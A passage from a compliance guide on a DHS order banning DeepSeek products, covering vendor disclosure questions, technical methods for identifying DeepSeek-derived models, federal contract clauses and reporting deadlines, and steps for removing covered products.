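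Routing of this kind is an ordinary commercial service. Microsoft's model router, for example, chooses a model for each prompt, and the version released in November 2025 could choose DeepSeek V3.1. Customers could limit the router to models they had approved. An agency should therefore ask for the vendor's routing settings as well as the list of models.

### US products built on Chinese models

A clear recent case of a missing disclosure involves Cursor, a popular American coding assistant. In March 2026 its maker, Anysphere, launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A user soon found an identifier in the software's traffic that pointed to Kimi. Anysphere confirmed this, and one of its founders said the company should have mentioned it from the start. Anysphere said about a quarter of the computing used for the final model had gone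 into the Kimi base and the rest into its own training.

Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American company, under an authorised commercial arrangement. If asked about its suppliers, Cursor's maker, Anysphere, could therefore have named Fireworks without mentioning the Chinese model. The DeepSeek order does not cover Kimi, but a vendor could in the same way fail to mention that its product is built on a DeepSeek model.

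The evidence in an earlier case is weaker. In October 2025 Cognition, another American company, released a coding model called SWE-1.5 and said only that it was built on a leading open-source model. Developers suspected that the base model was one of the GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu. An agency that received Cognition's description from a vendor should have treated the base model as unidentified, whether or not the suspicion was right.

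A third example involves DeepSeek itself. In November 2025 the San Francisco company Deep Cogito promoted Cogito v2.1 as the best open-weight model from a US company. Deep Cogito acknowledged that it had made the model by further training a DeepSeek base. But a buyer who asked only for "an American model" could still have received Cogito, which the order covers on the middle reading of the third-party clause.

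### Questions to send to vendors

An agency can send these eight questions to any vendor whose product might contain a language model. The questions about training data and code matter mainly if the agency adopts the broad reading of the third-party clause. The others are worth asking whichever reading it adopts.

1. Which AI models can process our requests? Give the exact version of each, including optional models, models that a router may select and backups for when the usual model fails.
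2. What base model did the developer of each one start from? Name every earlier model whose weights the developer further trained, merged or compressed to make it.
3. Which company runs each model, and in which country? Can any prompt, file, log or usage data reach DeepSeek?
4. Did the developer knowingly train any of these models on a DeepSeek model's output? If so, which DeepSeek model was it, and how much of the training data came from it?
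5. Does the product contain any DeepSeek software libraries, or code that you know a DeepSeek model wrote?
6. How do you know? Attach an AI bill of materials that includes each model's ancestors, and written statements from the suppliers that run the models.
7. Can you block every DeepSeek model for our account, including as a backup, and show us the setting?
8. Will you notify us in writing before you or a supplier adds or replaces a model, and update these answers when that happens?

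## Technical checks for a DeepSeek model

Because a vendor may not know which model its supplier uses, an agency needs its own ways to check. Searching its network logs is easiest, but this finds little beyond DeepSeek's own services. If the agency has a model's files, it can often identify the model from them. If it can reach a product only through the vendor's interface, it has to infer the model from the product's text output, and the best published methods still make mistakes.

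### Network and DNS logs

Before a program contacts DeepSeek's servers, it normally looks up DeepSeek's domain name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. An agency that logs these lookups can search them for DeepSeek's name to find employees who use the app or website on the agency's network, as well as software on agency machines that calls DeepSeek's API. The Commerce Department's ban was aimed at the same kind of use. According to SC Media's *DeepSeek prohibited across US Commerce Department bureaus*, a letter told staff not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek".

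Searching only for DeepSeek's own domains may not be enough. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices* reports that two members of Congress cited research finding that DeepSeek's code could share user data with China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Analysts can also search for connections to such companies, but those matches are weaker evidence because unrelated apps contact them too.

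Even a match on DeepSeek's name doesn't prove that anyone used a model. An employee may have opened the website to read a research paper. A server that contacts the API every few seconds all night is much more suspicious.

Searching the agency's log misses most of what the third-party clause covers. If a help-desk vendor's server calls DeepSeek, the lookup happens on the vendor's network, and the agency's log contains only the vendor's name. If the agency rents R1 from Amazon, the log contains Amazon's name, and encryption hides which model the request was for.

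The agency's cloud account is a better place to look for models that it rents itself. Amazon's CloudTrail log records the model that each Bedrock request called, and Microsoft's Foundry lists the model behind each deployment. Administrators should search every account the agency holds, including commercial accounts outside its government cloud.

### Model files on agency machines

Model weights are fairly easy to find because they take up so much space. R1 has 671 billion parameters and occupies roughly 700 gigabytes. A compressed copy of one of the small distilled models may take up only five gigabytes, but that is still unusually large for a file on an office computer. Analysts can search for large files in common weight formats, such as safetensors and GGUF. They also need to know how each program stores its models. Ollama, for example, saves weights in files named with long strings of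 letters and digits and keeps the model's name in a separate small file.

A model's configuration file usually has a field for its architecture, which for R1 is "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM". A vendor that renames the model will often leave this field unchanged, because other software uses it to load the weights.

However, the field describes only a model's design, so Moonshot's Kimi K2 has the same entry even though it was trained independently. The Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 is listed there as Llama, even though DeepSeek published it.

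The tokenizer files can resolve both cases. A tokenizer splits text into the fragments that a model reads, and its files list every fragment along with special markers, such as the one that opens a user's turn. DeepSeek uses distinctive markers, including in its distilled Llama and Qwen models. Kimi K2 has a different tokenizer. A developer can rename a marker but can't easily swap one tokenizer for another, because the model has learned a separate set of numbers for each fragment.

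A matching cryptographic hash is the strongest evidence that a file is from a DeepSeek model. Hugging Face publishes hashes for the large files it hosts, so an agency can compile a list of hashes for DeepSeek's files without downloading the models. The list should also include hashes for popular compressed versions, which are often published by people outside DeepSeek.

| Check | After renaming | After compression | After further training |
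|---|---|---|---|
| File or folder name | Fails | Works if the name is unchanged | Works if the name is unchanged |
| Architecture field | Works | Usually works, though the label can differ | Usually works |
| Tokenizer files | Work | Usually work | Usually work |
| Hash of the weights | Works | Fails unless the list includes that version | Fails |
| Comparison of the weights | Works | Probably works | Usually works |

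A vendor that wants to hide a model's origin can edit the first three. It can also encrypt the files inside its installer, in which case the agency needs the vendor's help to read them.

### Comparing two sets of weights

When the labels conflict or are missing, an analyst can compare the models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. Two models trained from different random weights therefore have no reason to have similar units in the same positions. If one model was trained from the other's finished weights, units in the same position will usually still resemble each other.

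The null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are independent, which holds if training began from separate random weights. To test it, the analyst measures how similar every unit in one model is to every unit in the other, finds the best one-to-one matching, and calculates how closely that matching follows the original order (a Spearman rank correlation). Under the null hypothesis, every order is equally likely, so the analyst can calculate an exact p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong between unrelated models. The analyst then combines the p-values from all the layers.

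Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama and correctly identified all 69 related pairs out of 210 possible pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had started from Llama 2 and been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original total. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different starting weights, and the shared data alone did not cause the test to link them.

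A dishonest developer could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units. A second version compares two internal signals that a shuffle should reorder in the same way. It does not guarantee exact p-values, but it can compare models with different architectures, and it traced layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the larger Llama 3.1-8B. Merged models also seem to be traceable. *FNF* (2026) describes a method, based on internal activity, that identified the sources of a Japanese model made by combining three others.

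None of the 21 models resembles R1, which splits most of its layers into hundreds of smaller networks. Someone should try the test on models of that kind before an agency depends on it. The comparison also needs a copy of DeepSeek's weights, but the order requires agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, so an agency would probably need CISA's permission to keep a copy for testing.

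### Why asking the model proves little

An agency with access only to a vendor's chatbot can't reliably identify the model by asking it, because the answer often depends on hidden instructions. If there are none, Qwen2.5's standard chat format, for instance, inserts the sentence "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." A vendor can insert any other name just as easily.

Without such an instruction, a model may repeat a name from its training data. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek's V3 identified itself as ChatGPT. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, and four of those named DeepSeek. One of the four was from TNG, a German company that has built models by merging DeepSeek's weights, so even a wrong answer can hint at what a model was built from.

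Some models identify themselves more reliably. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. But the researchers queried them directly, without a vendor's instructions. An agency should investigate if a product identifies itself as DeepSeek, but any other answer is almost no evidence of which model the product uses.

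### Tests through a vendor's interface

Researchers have developed better tests that use only a product's answers. To check whether a product runs a version of R1, an agency could use the test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), which gives the product and R1 the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. The test uses prompts without an obvious continuation, because almost any model can complete "To be or not to".

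Unrelated models normally agree some of the time, so the tester also measures how often the product agrees with several control models that are definitely not its ancestors. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the product agrees with R1 no more often than with that control. The tester uses a z-test to check whether the difference between the two rates is larger than chance would explain, and applies the Holm–Bonferroni method to tighten the threshold for multiple comparisons. The product counts as derived from R1 only if it agrees with R1 significantly more often than with every control.

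As a made-up example, suppose the product agrees with R1 on 41% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 28%. That gives a z-score of about 6.1. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a billion tests.

Besides chance, two unrelated models may agree because they learned from similar data or do the same specialised job. Precision, the share of flags that were right, fell slightly as Nikolić and colleagues added prompts, because the larger samples picked up weaker similarities unrelated to ancestry. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision on the study's more varied set of models was below 10%.

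The method also works poorly with the way vendors package their models. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, retested it by giving some models plain text and others text in a chat format. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the method found only 19% of related pairs, compared with 82% when every model received plain text.

The Stemma test uses multiple-choice questions. Correct answers reveal little about a model's origin because many models give them, so the tester looks for questions on which the suspected parent model reliably chooses the same wrong option and an unrelated model usually does not. The 40 best questions form the parent's fingerprint. The tester asks the product each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and calculates the share of the 160 answers that repeat the parent's mistake.

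In one comparison, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched on 10. With random questions, the counts were closer, at 32 and 21. Stemma has no formal null hypothesis, so the tester sets a threshold from the scores of model pairs known to be unrelated.

An agency may also want to check whether a product is really running the model its vendor named. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that the answers came from the claimed model under some legitimate configuration. The tester runs their own copy of the claimed model and uses it to score how surprising each answer is compared with what the model would typically write. Ordinary settings, such as a higher temperature (which makes a model's word choices more random), shift all the scores together, so the tester first adjusts for this.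 The tester then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above the expected level. In the main experiments, the limit for this count was between five and eight out of 200 answers.

When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the substitutes, secretly supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected it every time in all four set-ups. At 5%, the detection rate was between 56% and 96%. Close relatives of the claimed model were harder to detect, and the test almost always missed one deployment of an older Qwen model.

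| What the test measures | Models tested | Answers needed | Detection rate | False alarms | Tested on DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the next token | Over 600, with up to 4 billion parameters | 3,000 | 80–90% | 5–10% of flags were wrong | Not on full-size models such as R1 |
| Shared wrong answers | 56, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | 160, plus calibration | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs | Only on models distilled from DeepSeek's |
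| Answers that the claimed model finds surprising | Two claimed models and six substitutes | 200 | 33–100% for the main substitutes, at 10% of answers | At most 6.9% at 26 ordinary honest services | Yes, as a substitute |

The last test is the only one of the three with results for a current DeepSeek model, but it has two serious limits for an agency. It requires the weights of the model the vendor claims to use, so it can check a claim of Llama but not of GPT or Claude. It also shows only that some answers probably came from a different model, not that the model was DeepSeek.

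*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a way to identify the substitute. A tester asks a service for random digits or strings, which language models produce with characteristic biases, and compares the results with those from a library of known models. When a substitute supplied 30% of the answers, the method detected it with 80 queries in 85% of trials on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. These figures exclude the pairs of models that were hardest to tell apart. The method also distinguished between copies of one open-weight model at different hosts in 14 of 15 comparisons, apparently because the hosts compress and run it differently. An honest vendor could therefore look suspicious if the agency took its reference answers from another host.

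Real products are also harder to test than the services in these experiments. A help-desk tool may accept only tickets and return only summaries, leaving no way to ask for random digits. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that identification becomes much less accurate on constrained tasks such as rewriting. Most products also add their own instructions to each prompt. When a service did this while running the model it advertised, Mei and colleagues' test still flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Agencies should ask vendors for a test connection to the model without the product's instructions, and for the settings used in the product.

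These error rates also apply only if the vendor isn't trying to evade the test. As *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out, a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and send them to the advertised model.

### The problem of distilled models

Ancestry tests will generally miss a model distilled from DeepSeek's answers, because it need not contain DeepSeek's weights. Zhu and colleagues define a student model as independent of its teacher if the two started from separate weights. Stemma's test set includes Qwen, Mistral and Falcon models that developers trained on output from DeepSeek's models, and it classes them as relatives of those three families. A finding of no DeepSeek ancestry is correct for these models, but it could mislead an agency that has decided the order covers distillation.

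Tests that compare writing can lead to the opposite mistake, a false match. A student model trained on R1's outputs may reproduce R1's phrasing and reasoning habits so closely that an agency concludes the model uses R1's weights. A model whose training data included DeepSeek's answers from the web could cause the same confusion.

Detecting distillation requires a different comparison. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the suspect model and several reference models answer the same questions, and the possible teacher model scores how likely it would have been to write each answer. If the suspect's answers consistently score higher than the reference models' answers, the suspect may have been distilled from the teacher.

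*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that identified DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidate teachers for all seven distilled models tested. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers hid R1's written reasoning and used only its final answers. R1's reasoning is public, so an agency may still be able to test for R1, but the method would be of little use for a teacher that shows only its answers. Choosing the best of ten candidates is also easier than deciding whether a product had any DeepSeek teacher at all.

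Other approaches depend on DeepSeek's cooperation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact tests of whether one model derives from another, but they require the original developer's training data. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) makes distillation easier to detect by planting a signal in the teacher model's answers beforehand, which only the company running the teacher can do. For distilled models, the developer's training records will usually be better evidence than any test an agency can run.

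### What to do with a flag

Suppose an agency screens 400 products, 3% of which are built on DeepSeek. Its test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the error rates are similar to those of the published tests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on DeepSeek | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Not built on DeepSeek | 19 | 369 | 388 |
| Total | 30 | 370 | 400 |

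Only about 36% of the flags are right. The test has a low error rate, but it could wrongly flag any of 388 products and correctly flag only 12. For the same reason, an agency can't expect the 90–95% precision that Nikolić and colleagues achieved. In the larger of their two collections, 72% of the models were derived from others.

An agency that removed all 30 products would remove 19 of them needlessly. It should treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and then look for a different kind of evidence. For example, the vendor could show it the model's configuration and tokenizer files, or the host's record of which model answered the agency's requests. If the product handles sensitive data, the agency can switch off the AI feature in the meantime. Zhang, Safronov and Martin likewise warn against using Stemma's score as the sole basis for enforcement.

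A second test can help if it works differently from the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 91% of the products that both tests flagged would be built on DeepSeek. In practice the mistakes will overlap, since both tests might wrongly flag a model trained on a lot of DeepSeek's text.

The share of flags that are right also depends on which products the agency tests. Suppose log and file checks have already found eight of the 12 DeepSeek products. If the agency then tests the other 392, only about 16% of its flags will be right, because only four of those products use DeepSeek. If it can narrow the search to 40 products whose base model nobody has identified, and all four are in that group, about 67% will be right. Agencies should therefore save these tests for products whose base model is still unknown after they have done the log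 and file checks and read the vendor's documents.

A product that passes is probably not built on DeepSeek. In the example, only about one in 300 products that pass is built on it. But the result applies only until the vendor changes the model.

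## What contractors must check, report and replace

The DHS order instructs agencies. Contractors' duties come from a clause in each contract, and two versions are in use. The older one, from 2023, is clause 52.204-30, "Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders". Newer contracts may instead contain clause 52.240-91, "Security Prohibitions and Exclusions", which has different reporting deadlines.

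### Which clause applies

The newer clause comes from the Trump administration's overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which moved the FASCSA rules into Part 40. In *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-23) for FAR Part 40*, DHS's chief procurement officer, Paul Courtney, told the department's contracting staff to use the new text in new solicitations and contracts from 3 November 2025. His instruction covers only DHS's own purchases. Other agencies have made the same change separately, including the Treasury Department and the Office of Personnel Management, each in a document titled *RFO Deviation Part 40*. The Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026) also has the new layout.

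The codified FAR still contained the older clause after its March 2026 update, and DHS contracting officers can choose whether to amend existing contracts. A company with several federal customers could therefore be subject to both clauses at once, and it needs to check each contract.

| | 52.204-30 | 52.240-91 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 3 business days | Within 72 hours |
| Follow-up | Within 10 business days of the first report | Within 72 hours of discovering required information that the first report lacked |
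| Notable contents | What the contractor did to prevent the problem and will do in future | How the product works, how that affects the risk, and whether compliant alternatives exist |

### The procedure

The older clause sets out this procedure, and the newer one follows the same course apart from the differences in the table:

1. At least once every three months, the contractor searches SAM.gov for the phrase "FASCSA order". The contracting officer can set a different interval.
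2. If a new order could affect its supply chain, the contractor makes a reasonable inquiry into whether it has provided a banned product to the government or used one in contract work.
3. If it finds one, it reports the contract number, the product, the banned source or article, the supplier, the brand and model number, and any readily available information about mitigation. On an indefinite delivery contract, under which agencies place separate orders, it reports to the office that manages the contract and to the office behind each affected order.
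4. In the follow-up, it adds any further mitigation and explains its efforts to keep banned products out.
5. It puts the substance of the clause into its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial products.
6. On a contract that several agencies use, it promptly removes a banned source's products when the contracting officer tells it to.

If a contractor discovers on Monday 26 October 2026 that a help-desk tool it supplies to a civilian agency calls DeepSeek's API, its first report under the older clause is due by Thursday 29 October. If it files that day, the follow-up is due by Friday 13 November, because Veterans Day on 11 November is a federal holiday and does not count. Filing earlier brings the follow-up deadline forward, so a contractor that reports on Tuesday 27 October must follow up by 10 November.

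Under the newer clause, a contractor that makes the discovery at 10 a.m. on Monday has until 10 a.m. on Thursday. The difference between the two clauses' deadlines is larger before a weekend. A contractor that makes the discovery at noon on Friday 23 October has until Wednesday 28 October under the older clause, but only until noon on Monday 26 October under the newer one.

Neither deadline leaves much time to trace a model through several suppliers. Under the newer clause, a contractor can report "as much information as is known", so it should report the tool first and identify the exact model afterwards. The reporting duty in that clause also covers products the contractor "has reason to suspect" are prohibited. If an agency tells a contractor that its technical test has flagged a tool, the contractor would be unwise to wait for proof before reporting it.

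### Finding the order on SAM.gov

It is unclear whether or when DHS listed the DeepSeek order on SAM.gov. Bot Mutiny and Johnson both rely on the Federal Register document and do not mention a SAM.gov entry. The intelligence community's Acronis order appeared on SAM.gov more than two months after it took effect.

A contractor should search SAM.gov and keep a dated copy of the result, even if the search finds nothing. The Acronis entry that Crowell & Moring reproduce has separate fields for the date an order became active and the date the entry was created. The creation date can help a company explain why it did not act sooner.

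According to GSA's guidance for contractors (2023), each entry's "Additional Information" field shows whether the order is an exclusion order or a removal order. The distinction matters for DeepSeek because the third-party clause reportedly appears only in the removal duty. Searching for an American software vendor by name will not help, because the order names DeepSeek and not the companies that build on its models.

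An order's absence from SAM.gov probably would not excuse a contractor that ignored it. The quarterly search covers only SAM.gov, but the duty to inquire begins when the contractor "identifies" a new order, and the clause does not limit this to orders found on SAM.gov. A company that read the Federal Register notice in October had arguably identified the order then. The government can also write an unlisted order into a solicitation, which makes the order binding on the resulting contract.

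### Contracts older than the order

Under both clauses, an order issued after the solicitation date binds the contractor only if the government amends the solicitation or modifies the contract to include it. The contractor must check and report either way. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, drew this distinction after the Acronis order. A company with a 2024 contract might therefore be free to keep supplying a DeepSeek-based tool but still have to report it within days.

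This arrangement makes more sense from the agency's side. The agency must remove the tool from its systems whatever the contract says, and it may learn from the contractor's report that the tool contains DeepSeek. It can then modify the contract, stop using the tool or seek an exception.

Companies that bid after DHS issued the order but before it became public may have made inaccurate statements about an order they had no way to find. The standard bid representation in the newer rules covers any applicable order "in effect on the date the solicitation was issued". The order already existed in August 2026, so the rule protecting contractors from later orders does not help companies that responded to solicitations issued that month. A company that offered a DeepSeek-based tool in September under one of those solicitations should correct any inaccurate statement now that the order is public.

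Some older contracts may contain neither clause. The 2023 interim rule (Justia, 2023) requires contracting officers to add 52.204-30 when they exercise an option or otherwise extend a contract, so a long contract that has not been extended since December 2023 could still lack it.

GSA's governmentwide contracts use an alternate version of the older clause, in which GSA checks the "yes" boxes for orders from DHS, the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Once GSA has removed a banned product from one of these contracts, the order automatically applies to later purchases under that contract. The DeepSeek order could therefore stop the Defense Department from buying a product through a GSA contract, even though the order does not bind that department. An ordinary Defense Department contract is subject only to the Defense Secretary's orders.

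### What a reasonable inquiry can miss

A reasonable inquiry is one "designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" about banned articles or a banned source's products. It does not have to include an internal or third-party audit.

A reasonable inquiry takes more than searching the accounts for DeepSeek's name, because a company also possesses its subcontracts, its suppliers' technical documents, its cloud logs and the settings of its own software. If the purchasing department finds no invoice from DeepSeek but an engineer's configuration file lists R1, the company had the information, and an inquiry that left out the engineers would be hard to call reasonable.

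The standard is much less effective when the model is inside a supplier's product. Cursor's maker launched Composer 2 without saying that it was built on a Chinese model. If a contractor used a similar product built on DeepSeek, it could search everything it held, find nothing and still comply with the clause, but the agency would still have a DeepSeek model to remove.

The contractor could ask the supplier, but the definition does not clearly require it to obtain information it lacks. The definition also gives the contractor a small incentive not to ask, because the supplier's answer becomes information in the contractor's possession and may have to be reported. An agency can remove that incentive by sending its own questions through the contractor. A careful contractor would ask anyway, because otherwise it will learn about the model from its customer.

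Subcontractors must make their own inquiries and reports once they identify a new order, but neither clause requires the contractor to pass the quarterly SAM.gov search down to them. A small supplier that never looks at SAM.gov might never learn of the order. GSA tells contractors to require the same checks "at all tiers", which appears to go further than the clause, and recommends a plan for regular communication with subcontractors. The simplest solution is for the main contractor to send every relevant supplier a copy of the DeepSeek order and ask for a written reply.

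A contractor may be unable to add a federal clause to its contract for mass-market software. When it pays for an online AI tool by card, it usually accepts the vendor's standard terms and has little power to change them.

### Is a vendor's DeepSeek-based tool prohibited?

The clauses forbid products or services that a banned source "produced or provided" and covered articles that an order prohibits. An American vendor's tool built on a DeepSeek model does not clearly fall into either category.

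The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so the vendor of a third-party tool is not a banned source. But a tool that calls DeepSeek's API supplies a DeepSeek service to its users, and a tool that runs R1 contains weights that DeepSeek produced. A contractor who provides the tool arguably provides that service or those weights too.

The vendor could answer that the contractor supplies only the finished tool. The newer clause gives this argument some support, because its Kaspersky provision expressly covers products that include software Kaspersky developed "in whole or in part", while its FASCSA provision has no such words. But FASCSA defines a source as a supplier "at any tier". A supplier several tiers down usually reaches the government only through another company's product, so the definition would do little if a banned component were allowed whenever another company packaged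 it.

The tool may instead be a prohibited covered article. It is certainly a covered article, but the order may not "prohibit" it, because third-party products reportedly appear only in the removal duty. The clauses define a FASCSA order to include one that requires removal, which suggests that a removal duty can be enough to prohibit a product. It would also be strange if a contractor could properly deliver something that the agency had to remove at once.

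This argument is strongest for tools on agency systems. The removal duty does not clearly cover a tool that runs only on the contractor's own computers. That tool's status under the ban depends on whether it contains or calls something that DeepSeek itself produced or provided.

| Tool | Does it include a DeepSeek product or service? | Does the removal duty cover it? | Should the contractor report it? |
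|---|---|---|---|
| Calls DeepSeek's API from an agency's system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs R1 on an agency's system | Yes | Yes, on the middle and broad readings | Yes |
| Runs R1 on the contractor's own system, for contract work | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Runs an American company's model distilled from R1, on an agency's system | No | Only on the broad reading | Ask the contracting officer in writing |

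The reporting duty for new orders is worded more broadly than the ban. It covers a product "subject to" an order. That includes a third-party tool that an agency must remove, even if the contractor disputes that the order prohibits supplying it. A contractor can report the tool without conceding that the ban applies.

The provision on removal from multi-agency contracts is narrower because it mentions only products or services from a banned source. GSA could use it against a chatbot that runs R1, but would have difficulty using it against a model trained on R1's answers.

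### Using DeepSeek inside the company

The clauses also forbid contractors to use banned products "as part of the performance of the contract", a phrase the government has not defined. After the Acronis order, National Law Review expected most companies to do "some risk balancing" until the government defined it.

JD Supra's *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban*, written when contractors feared a FASCSA order against Claude, states that such orders do not cover internal or commercial operations unrelated to federal contract work. The newer clause supports this. Its rule on Huawei and similar equipment applies to a contractor's use "regardless of whether that use is in performance of work under a Federal contract". Its FASCSA rule has no equivalent wording, and the omission appears deliberate because the same clause includes it for Huawei.

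A contractor's marketing department can probably use a DeepSeek model to write advertisements for private customers. But a programmer probably cannot use a DeepSeek-based coding assistant to write an agency's software, because the agency is paying for that work. Running R1 on the company's own computer does not change this, because DeepSeek still produced the model.

Many uses fall between these two. A company might use one chatbot to summarise all its meetings, including those about an agency's project, or one accounting program to prepare invoices for every customer. The summaries look like contract work if the project team relies on them. The invoices are harder to classify, because billing is part of running the company but also necessary under the contract.

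Given DHS's concern about sensitive prompts, a sensible test is whether agency information or work for the agency passes through the model. This test is not a legal definition, and a contracting officer could be stricter. A company that wants to keep DeepSeek for private customers should block it for staff on federal work and keep records showing the block was in place.

The definition of information technology excludes equipment a contractor acquires "incidental to a Federal contract", which may include a developer's laptop. This exclusion gives a contractor little protection if the laptop has a DeepSeek model on it, because information technology is only one of the four kinds of covered article and the ban on a banned source's products applies to "any products or services".

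### Waivers and replacements

A contractor that cannot replace a product quickly can ask for a waiver when the government proposes to add a new order to its contract. Under the older clause, the contractor must identify the product, the banned source and the supplier, and explain why it provides or uses the product. Under the newer clause, it must provide more information, including any compliant alternatives.

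The older clause requires waivers to come from "the issuing official", which for this order means DHS, although National Law Review wrote that the contracting officer may grant them. Under the clause, the contracting officer decides only whether to pursue a waiver, and may refuse and take "other appropriate action" instead. On a new purchase, the officer can choose a bidder that does not need a waiver.

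The contractor should not treat a pending waiver request as permission. It should also ask whether the agency has sought an exception from CISA. An exception lets the agency keep the product in its systems, but the contractor still needs a waiver to provide or use something its contract prohibits.

Without a waiver, the contractor has to replace the model or the whole product once the order applies to its contract. If a tool uses R1 through an American cloud provider, the contractor could have to choose another model and retest the tool. A vendor that has trained R1 further may have to repeat that training on a different base model. Commercial contracts generally change only by written agreement, so the contractor should discuss the cost of the replacement and the time it needs before signing the modification.

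### False or missing reports

A contractor first risks making a false statement when it bids. PilieroMazza warns that submitting an offer without disclosing a banned product counts as a representation that the offer includes none. If that representation is false and the contractor wins the contract, it could be liable under the False Claims Act.

That act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. A company can be liable without intending fraud if it acted in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. A manager who suspects that a tool runs R1 and tells staff not to look is therefore at much greater risk than one who asked the supplier directly and got a false answer.

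A contractor that finds a banned product and doesn't report it breaches the contract. The agency could terminate the contract, record the failure in the company's performance history or, in a serious case, begin proceedings to bar it from federal work. If the contractor keeps sending invoices while hiding the product, the government may argue that the invoices were false claims.

The government would have to prove that the violation was material, meaning capable of affecting its decision to pay. Courts look at how the agency behaved when it knew the facts. If the agency learned of the DeepSeek model and kept paying without objection, the government's case would be weaker, but a contractor that hid the model could not easily use that defence.

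## Removing the products or asking for an exception

An agency that finds a covered DeepSeek product must remove it "immediately" or seek an exception. Published accounts of the order give no removal method or completion date. The closest precedent is DHS's 2017 ban on Kaspersky Lab's antivirus software. Agencies removed Kaspersky-branded products within about eight months, but took much longer to remove Kaspersky code from other companies' products.

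### What "immediately" requires

Agencies had to find the products before they could remove them, so none could have removed everything on 24 July. The order's advice for the interim allows for some delay.

One workable way to read "immediately" is to treat stopping a product's use separately from removing it. An agency can usually stop using a product on the day it finds it. Deleting copies or testing a replacement may take weeks, and for those steps "immediately" should mean without avoidable delay. An agency should not assume it has 180 days, because DHS included that period, which runs until 27 January 2027, in its Acronis order but not in its DeepSeek order.

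| Product | How to stop its use | How to finish removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | Block it on agency networks and devices | Uninstall the app and close work accounts |
| Program that calls DeepSeek's API | Revoke the key that gives it access | Delete the code and settings that make the calls |
| Model rented through the agency's cloud account | Shut down the deployment | Block DeepSeek models in every agency account |
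| Weights on agency machines | Stop the program that runs them | Delete the weights and every copy |
| Vendor's product that can switch models | Turn off the AI feature | Have the vendor change the model, then retest the product |
| Vendor's product that cannot switch | Turn off the feature or the whole product | Export the agency's data and end the service |

Blocking the app does nothing about data that staff have already sent to China, so the agency should also find out what they typed into it. Deleting the model weights means searching backups, shared drives and developers' laptops for copies, including compressed or further-trained versions under other names. The agency should keep its logs of prompts and answers, because these can be federal records.

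Deleting a model's weights is simpler than removing antivirus software, which installs itself deep in a computer's operating system. Weights do nothing until another program loads them. In 2017 the cybersecurity specialist Troy Newman told Congress that uninstalling Kaspersky's software might leave components behind, and recommended replacing the hard drive, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Survey of Compliance with the DHS Directive* (2018). With a model, replacing the drive would make sense only if someone had run suspicious code that came with it.

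Switching a vendor's product to another model can change its answers even if the interface looks the same. For example, a tool that sorts benefit claims might start sending different claims for human review. The agency should compare the old and new results before relying on the replacement. If it has already turned DeepSeek off, it can use saved results for the comparison.

If the vendor cannot switch, the agency may have to end the contract early and pay the vendor's termination costs. Waiting for the contract to expire would leave the product running in breach of the order. The agency may also be unable to renew the contract, because FASCSA orders bar agencies from "extending or renewing" contracts for banned products, according to PilieroMazza. This restriction is clearer for DeepSeek's own products than for a vendor's tool, because the third-party clause reportedly appears only in the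 removal requirement.

### When DeepSeek is one option among many

Suppose a vendor's chatbot offers eight models, including DeepSeek's R1. Whether turning R1 off is enough depends on where its weights are stored and who can turn it back on.

If the vendor's installer put R1's weights on an agency machine, the agency has to delete them rather than just turn the option off, because they are a DeepSeek product on an agency system whether or not anyone uses them. If the weights are on the vendor's servers, the agency has nothing to delete, and reliably blocking R1 for its account should satisfy the order. A strict reader could object that the vendor still developed the product using DeepSeek, but that objection would apply equally after the vendor had deleted R1 for all its customers.

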